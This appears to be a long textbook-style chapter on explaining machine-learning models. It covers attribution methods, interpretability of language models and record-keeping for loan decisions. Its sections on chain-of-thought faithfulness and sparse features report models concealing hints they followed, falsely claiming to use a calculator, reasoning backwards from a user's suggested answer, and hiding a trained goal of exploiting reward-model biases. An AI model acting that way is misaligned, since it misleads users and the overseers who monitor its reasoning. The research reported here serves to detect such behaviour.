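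Without a standard, practitioners often compare several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

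feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on models of criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network on the criminal risk data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of similar pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression.

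Practitioners in an online study were shown conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used arbitrary rules to choose between them, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Ana's top two features are the missed payment and income when the baseline is the average applicant, but the missed payment and debt when the baseline is her colleague. The feature agreement is only 50%, although both sets of Shapley values are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question of which method is right is usually badly posed, because each defines importance through its own baseline, neighbourhood or path. It proposes that studies report these choices with the attributions. A disagreement points to an error only if it remains after the analyst has made the choices match.

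The same caution applies to Pratama and Tseng's finding that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on the credit data but ordered them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest. A sound explanation should show this if half of the applicants earn less than the baseline, but Pratama and Tseng also treat it as a sign of instability.

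The format of the data can also affect an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and grouped one feature, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the version of the test, kept the same class and had a large change in the SHAP value for age. The ranking of features hardly changed. Readers of such an explanation can therefore trust the ranking more than the size of the SHAP value for age.

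Agreement between explanation methods offers some reassurance. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns on German credit data for loan duration, loan amount, the applicant's current account status and some levels of savings. It treats such agreement as a practical sign of robustness. However, LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on artificial inputs, so a model built to deceive can fool both at once.

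### The impossibility theorem

Even if every method agreed, the attributions might not answer a person's question about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from a large family of methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a small rise in income would raise an applicant's score.

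The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

It also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the person's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the question concerns. Second, for any chosen behavior within that range, the class of possible models must contain one with that behavior and simple straight-line pieces outside the range. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

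An example with one feature shows why the proof works. An applicant earns £50,000, the baseline income is £20,000, and two models both give a score of 30 at the baseline and 60 to the applicant. In the first model, the score rises by one point per £1,000 of income. In the second, it rises to 65 at £45,000 and then falls by one point per £1,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 60 − 30 = +30 in both models, but a £1,000 raise would increase the applicant's score to 61 in the first and reduce it to 59 in the second.

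Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours and any attribution. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has some local property. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of detecting the property in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out in any model that lacks it. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

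A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality. The theorem means that even a correctly calculated attribution does not determine the model's local behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a result that attribution methods must disagree with one another, which the theorem does not establish.

Because "any model" includes contrived ones that training would never produce, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied each chosen feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, presumably because they describe the model near the input, but no method clearly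 beat guessing on images.

These results undermine advice based on Shapley values. They matter less for notices that only describe how an applicant differs from an approved reference, because Shapley values are based on that comparison.

### Replies to the theorem

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone does not rule out. SHAP values and anchors are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and a gradient is not informative if the model could be any smooth function. They become informative if the tree has a limited depth, or if the function's slope and curvature are small. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by adding a fact about the model, such as the maximum depth of its trees. The paper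 concludes that local explanations work reliably only for models that are already fairly simple, which strengthens the case for readable models.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning one number to each feature can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. Shapley interaction methods similarly give Ana's joint penalty its own number.

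A second impossibility result concerns feature rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, two equally accurate loan models might use different features, one a missed payment and the other the reminder letter that always follows it. A faithful ranking puts the missed payment above the letter for the first model and below it for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't contain ties. The paper proposes averaging over many models and accepting ties between correlated features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features predict default, but Ana needs a faithful ranking for the one model that refused her, even if the ranking would differ for other models.

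Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model directly instead of relying on feature attribution. For example, a tester can learn how a rise in income affects the output by raising the income and running the model again. Their guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. To find out whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, they need roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting an effect. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so eight runs would answer every question about its outputs.

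### Checking explanations by running the model

Running the model is especially useful when a language model writes the explanation, because fluent text can hide mistakes. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most important factors in a loan decision, specified whether each raised or lowered the risk, and told it to write a short rationale. In one case they audited, it described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed they lowered it. Restricting the prompt had not prevented this, so they recommend checking the generated text.

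Comparing the text with the attributions catches such reversals, but not errors in the attributions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAX, a method that tests the claims against the model. FAX has a language model draft an explanation and split it into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong, such as editing a feature that supposedly drove the decision. It then runs the model on the edited inputs, keeps the claims that pass, and removes or rewrites those that fail. It omits claims with unclear results or marks them with a warning.

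Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three game-playing models, each trained for a different goal, such as finding diamonds or avoiding violence. Another language model used each explanation to predict what the game-playing model would do in five edited situations, and the researchers compared these predictions with its actual choices. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the language model that wrote the explanations reflected on its draft without running any tests, only 18% were correct, so the gain came from the tests.

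More than half of the predictions were still wrong. The questions also came from the explanations, so a cautious explanation could lead to easier questions. However, the game avoids a flaw that Kim and colleagues found in benchmarks based on familiar tables of data. A language model can often guess the right label for a loan applicant from general knowledge, so its explanation gets a good score even if it doesn't describe the model.

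Such tests work only if they measure the effect that is claimed. Ana's explanation might include the claim that her high income counted against her. Running the model with a low income lowers her score from 35 to 15, which refutes the claim. Another applicant, with a low income, high debt and a missed payment, also scores 15, and their explanation might include the claim that debt counted against them. Removing the debt raises the score to 35, which is still a refusal. A test that compared only the decisions would reject this true claim, because the debt lowered the score by 20 points without changing the decision.

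## Explaining the outputs and inner workings of language models

When a language model writes an explanation of a loan decision, someone may want to know how the model produced that explanation. Language models take in a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and output new tokens one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

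Three contributions, for income, debt and the missed payment, could explain Ana's score, but a 200-token reply consists of 200 predictions. If the prompt has 500 tokens, a list of every prompt token's contribution to every reply token has 100,000 entries, and the effects of earlier reply tokens on later ones add another 19,900. Gradients can supply numbers for such a list, but few of the entries would mean much alone, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the rest of its sentence.

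### Removing parts of the prompt

An analyst can get a shorter list by dividing the prompt into sentences or paragraphs, removing one at a time, and measuring how much less likely the original reply becomes:

importance of part i = log P(reply | prompt) − log P(reply | prompt without i)

log P(reply | prompt) = Σ over tokens t of log P(token t | prompt and earlier reply tokens)

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

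Suppose a lender gives a language model one sentence each about Ana's income, debt and missed payment, and the model outputs "Refuse: high debt". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "Refuse" | Probability that "high debt" follows | Probability of the whole reply | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | – |
| income | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.05 |
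| debt | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 4.32 |
| missed payment | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | −0.18 |

Removing either the debt or the missed payment lowers the probability of a refusal by the same amount. But when the whole reply is scored, the missed payment gets negative importance, because removing it makes the model more likely to give debt as the reason. An analyst who wants to know why the model refused Ana should therefore score only the word "Refuse".

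If two sentences mention the same debt, removing only one may not change the model's output. Deleting the only sentence about debt leaves the model with no information about Ana's debts, while replacing it with "She has no debts" compares her with a debt-free applicant, so the analyst is again choosing a baseline. A deletion can also make the next sentence unclear, for example if "it" in "She repaid it in May" no longer refers to anything.

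Anyone who can submit prompts can use a version of this method. If the developer does not release token probabilities, an analyst can generate many replies to each version of the prompt and count the refusals. Changing only Ana's name, for example, would test whether the model treats applicants differently because of their names. The test would not show how the name affected the answer inside the model.

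### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the steps between a prompt and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

The model has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position with units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are easier to label. They call these units features. The term "internal feature" keeps them apart from features of the input, such as income. At layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

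a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ × x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ over layers k up to ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ × a_k

Here x_ℓ is the information entering the layer, a_ℓ holds the activations of the internal features, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. The two W terms are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

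To explain one prediction, the software links the active features in an attribution graph. It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where w_s→t is the weight connecting them. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the next feature. The links into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. The software then prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour, and a researcher groups the remaining features by meaning.

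In one published example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributes, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Removing "Dallas" from the prompt could have shown that the answer depended on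 that word, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

Intermediate steps could also matter to a professional using the model. When a prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name it. After the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. In another case, the model suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain, but it was unclear from the graph whether the model was distinguishing between diagnoses.

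### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in these cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the gap comes from the transcoder, which had a reconstruction error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a sample graph for a smaller, 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, while the rest began at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues used oddly capitalised, misspelled text to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused, but they could not trace the refusal to its origin because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

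The graphs also leave out part of the explanation because they treat attention patterns as fixed. When asked to choose which year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention patterns as well.

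The substitute can also reach the same output through different internal steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers. A graph is therefore a set of hypotheses, and those that matter for a decision need to be tested with their own interventions. Researchers outside Anthropic can now try the method on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring internal features, lists open-source versions for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

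### Reading the model's own reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model, but its explanation may not match how it produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their attribution graph, which maps the model's internal computation, showed one pathway estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out that it ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

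Many models write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. This text can be more informative than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer may depend on it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases:

- For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph, which showed the model taking the square root of 64.
- For the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation.
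- When a user suggested an answer to a problem involving the same cosine, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and presented the result as a calculation.

When the suggested answers were changed, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently arrived at whichever answer the user suggested, but the model still got the square-root problem right.

Hint experiments apply the same idea without looking inside the model. Researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could bias an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In one test, the correct option in every example question was (A), which made models more likely to choose (A) on the next question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint experiments on models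 trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that disclosure rates in that study were as low as 25% for some types of hint.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six types of misleading hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

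| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint was missing from the final answer in about two thirds of cases and from the reasoning in about one in eight. The results varied widely by model and hint. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers mentioned a hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8% of cases, but they usually left a leaked answer key out of the final answer.

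These figures are rough. Some of the 10,506 answers may have been mistakes the models would have made without a hint. Young's keywords for one hint type were "pattern" and "sequence", which could easily appear in reasoning about a biology question. A model can also mention a hint without admitting it relied on it. In related work, Young found that measured faithfulness could vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on how the reasoning was classified, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

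### Why written reasoning can leave out the cause

A model can settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that supports it. Boppana and colleagues, cited by Young, used models' internal activations to show that this often happens. Training can contribute too, because rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't directly encourage complete or readable reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the text may help the model calculate without describing the calculation, or may carry information in a hidden code.

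It is less clear whether models can recognise faults in their own reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers containing illogical shortcuts that the model did not acknowledge. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its answers with a verified shortcut. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also labelled a step as clearly illogical in 40 of the other 56 answers, so this result is weak evidence of awareness.

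Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. If the answer changes, it depended on the text; otherwise, the model probably did not need that part. Even incomplete reasoning can give an auditor something to investigate, such as a statement that the model is using a leaked answer key. But the model may also use the key without mentioning it. If a model's reasoning for refusing Ana mentions only her debt, an auditor should still vary her name and other details to see whether the decision changes.

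Newer models may need written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) states that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot easily compare the monitorability of different developers' models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Anthropic and OpenAI both report tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

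### Sparse autoencoders

An attribution graph and a chain of thought each explain one output. To explain a whole language model, researchers have tried to list the concepts it uses. Anthropic researchers argued in 2023 that a single neuron, the obvious place to look for a concept, is not a natural unit for people to understand. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons.

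Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Text about cats gives them activations of (1, 0), text about cars gives (−0.5, 0.87), and text about contracts gives (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it has no simple label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the combinations instead:

f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b)

x̂ = W_dec × f + c

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

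A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the activations x into a longer list of internal features f and tries to rebuild x from them. It learns W, b and c, and the penalty λ keeps most features at zero. In the example, an SAE could learn one feature for each combination. Multiplying the car activations by the three combinations gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so only the "car" feature is active. This works best when few concepts occur together, since a text about both cats and cars would activate the "cat" and "car" features at only half strength.

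A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, while an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. To label the features of either, researchers collect passages that activate a feature strongly or weakly, and a person or another language model proposes a description. In 2024, Anthropic identified millions of features in Claude Sonnet. According to a summary in the LessWrong discussion *i am the golden gate bridge*, the features responded to the same concept across different languages and in both text and images.

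Feature labels based on examples can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "sum ends in 5", but a fuller check showed that it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. Researchers tested the corrected label by replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the corrected label was right.

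Features can also reveal general tendencies. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to keep this secret. Reward models are the systems that score answers during training. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of 100 texts containing the same questions without the chat format. One bias was towards poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the hidden goal, which made the relevant features much easier to find.

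A dictionary of features can divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Transcoders with larger dictionaries captured more of the model, but their features tended to be more specialised, which made general concepts harder to find.

Interventions can mislead as well. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector (a set of numbers added to a model's activations) that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. A researcher who tested it at only one strength might wrongly conclude that it represented a single concept. A feature's label is more convincing if interventions have the expected effect at several strengths and on several prompts.

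### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the case for SAEs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are already understandable. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now says the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

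Cammarata also argues that neurons acquire new meanings by extending earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

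In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model was active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promoted the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

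Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across a network and still be interpretable.

Other results support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), from Goodfire, gave short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The test was easier than this figure suggests, because the comparison was with random text, and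 a passage about Colorado is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about Utah.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the specialised neurons that the model selects for each token. Its prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss on 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days without a break.

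This shows why readable neurons would not make a large model readable as a whole. It does not refute the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. The critics quoted in *Media Monitor* make a similar point. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

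SAEs could still be useful even if superposition is rare among neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little of it in those neurons but something similar in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information. An SAE trained on the residual stream might separate concepts that are mixed there.

For an auditor, the choice between neurons and trained features may depend on the task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no such training, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break down whole models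 into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on nearer-term uses, such as checking a model's activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not mention.

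## Tracing an output back to data, code and model version

An analyst who fully understands a model's internals may still not know which data shaped it, who approved it, or whether it is the version that scored Ana. That information is in records outside the model, which the lender has to create before anyone disputes a decision. If the lender has overwritten the old model without keeping a copy, no explanation method can recover it.

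### The records behind one refusal

To reconstruct Ana's refusal, an investigator needs the following records, shown here with made-up version labels.

| Record | In Ana's case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | "yes" for income, debt and missed payment | If staff have since corrected her file, a rerun scores a different applicant |
| Preprocessing code | P5, which turns her application into yes/no features | Nobody can tell whether a "no" came from her answer or a blank field |
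| Model version | M12 | A later version may give her another score |
| Threshold | 50 | A score of 35 does not by itself mean refusal |
| Training run | R12, with its code, settings and random seed | Nobody can tell how the model got its penalties |
| Dataset snapshot | D7, a frozen copy of past repayment records | The live records have changed since training |
| Approver | the head of credit risk | Nobody can say why the lender accepted the model |

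The input values, preprocessing code, model version and threshold are enough to repeat the calculation. The training run, snapshot and approver show how the lender came to use it. Preprocessing is easy to forget because it happens before the model runs. If P5 counts any debt above £8,000 as high and Ana owes £8,100, that cut-off contributed to her refusal as much as any number in the loan formula.

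### The lineage graph

Records are hard to search unless they also show how they connect. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for these connections in *PROV-DM* (2013). Its three basic terms are entity, activity and agent. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, summarises an entity as a thing with fixed aspects. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for activities or entities.

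Ana's lineage graph has six activities. Each row of this table is one of them, and the graph's links run from left to right.

| Entities used | Activity | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| repayment records | copying | snapshot D7 | data team |
| snapshot D7, training code, settings | training run R12 | model M12 | analyst |
| model M12, test results | approval | permission to use M12 with a threshold of 50 | head of credit risk |
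| Ana's application, code P5 | preprocessing | her three feature values | lending department |
| feature values, model M12 | scoring | score of 35 | lending department |
| score of 35, permission | decision | refusal | lending department |

An investigator traces the refusal backwards by finding the activity that generated it, looking up the entities that activity used, and repeating the step for each of them. The refusal leads to the score and the threshold, and the score leads to Ana's feature values and M12. The feature values lead through P5 to her application, where the investigator can check whether she missed a payment. M12 leads through R12 to the training code and D7. The 15-point penalty came from data if the code fitted it to the repayment records. If the code instead contains a fixed 15, someone typed it in, and the code's history should show who.

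The lender can also follow the same links forwards, from data to decisions. Suppose a fault in March recorded 300 on-time payments as missed. The links show that snapshots D7 and D8 contain those records, that M12 and M13 were trained on those snapshots, and that a separate model for setting credit limits was trained on D8. The lender can then list every decision that used any of the three models. The list includes Ana's refusal but excludes decisions that used a model trained in February.

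The list contains everything the fault could have affected, which is usually more than it did affect. For example, retraining without the 300 records might not change the loan formula. But if one of those records is Ana's, the fault also affected the feature values used to score her, and correcting those values would raise her score to 60.

Tracing works only if the entities are fixed. A link from R12 to "the repayment table" is useless if staff update the table every day, because the link will later lead to different data. Each data snapshot and model version therefore needs its own entry.

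### What the tools prove and what they assert

A content hash is a short string that software computes from every bit of a file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. If the lender stores M12's hash with Ana's score, an investigator can later hash the archived model and confirm that it is the same file. A match doesn't show that a model works well or that a dataset is free of errors.

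Registries keep versions of models and datasets under stable names, along with their status, such as "approved". Experiment records, usually created automatically, store the code version, settings, seed and results of each training run. People write the other documents, such as datasheets and model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 to describe a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and performance on different groups.

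An AI bill of materials brings much of this information together in a machine-readable list of a system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) sets out voluntary minimum contents. The list should give each model's version, hash, producer and predecessor, and each dataset's hash, origin and processing steps. The list's author, who may not be the model's producer, signs it digitally. An author without access to the model file should enter the hash as "unknown", so that readers can see it is missing. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the 2026 update to lists for ordinary software also added component hashes and an author signature.

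| Tool | What it can prove | What it only asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A file is the same as an earlier one | Nothing about whether the contents are right |
| Digital signature | Who signed a record, and that nobody has altered it since | That the record was true when they signed it |
| Registry | Which version was approved on a given date, if nobody can rewrite old entries | That the lending software used that version |
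| Experiment record | The code and settings that the software captured | That nothing else, such as a manual edit to the data, affected the run |
| Datasheet or model card | Nothing on its own | How people collected the data, or how well the model performs |
| AI bill of materials | The identity of the listed files, through their hashes | That the list is complete and the stated origins are true |

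The G7 list describes a system, not its individual decisions, so it could identify M12 but not connect it to Ana. That connection requires a runtime log.

Valid hashes for D7 and M12 don't prove that M12 came from D7. Proving it requires rerunning the training and getting the same model. This is easy for a five-number formula and hard for a neural network, though it is becoming more practical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent training runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model that produced identical curves. Matching hashes for the final weights would be stronger evidence.

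### Why the same input can give a different output

The loan formula gives Ana 35 every time. Training a network twice on the same data can produce different models, because a random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Language models also involve chance in use, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

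Sending the same prompt to the same model often doesn't reproduce the same output. For the September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

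The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests there are. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation about Ana. If two tokens are almost equally probable, those digits determine which one comes out, and every later token depends on that choice. Many people attribute the variation to the order in which a chip's parallel cores finish, but this is not the main cause,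 because repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

Using the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics chips can change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. A lender that relies on such a model should record its hardware and software versions as well as the seed, and should keep the original output. An auditor's rerun that approves Ana doesn't prove that the recorded refusal is false. Many reruns would show whether the model usually refuses her or splits almost evenly between refusal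 and approval.

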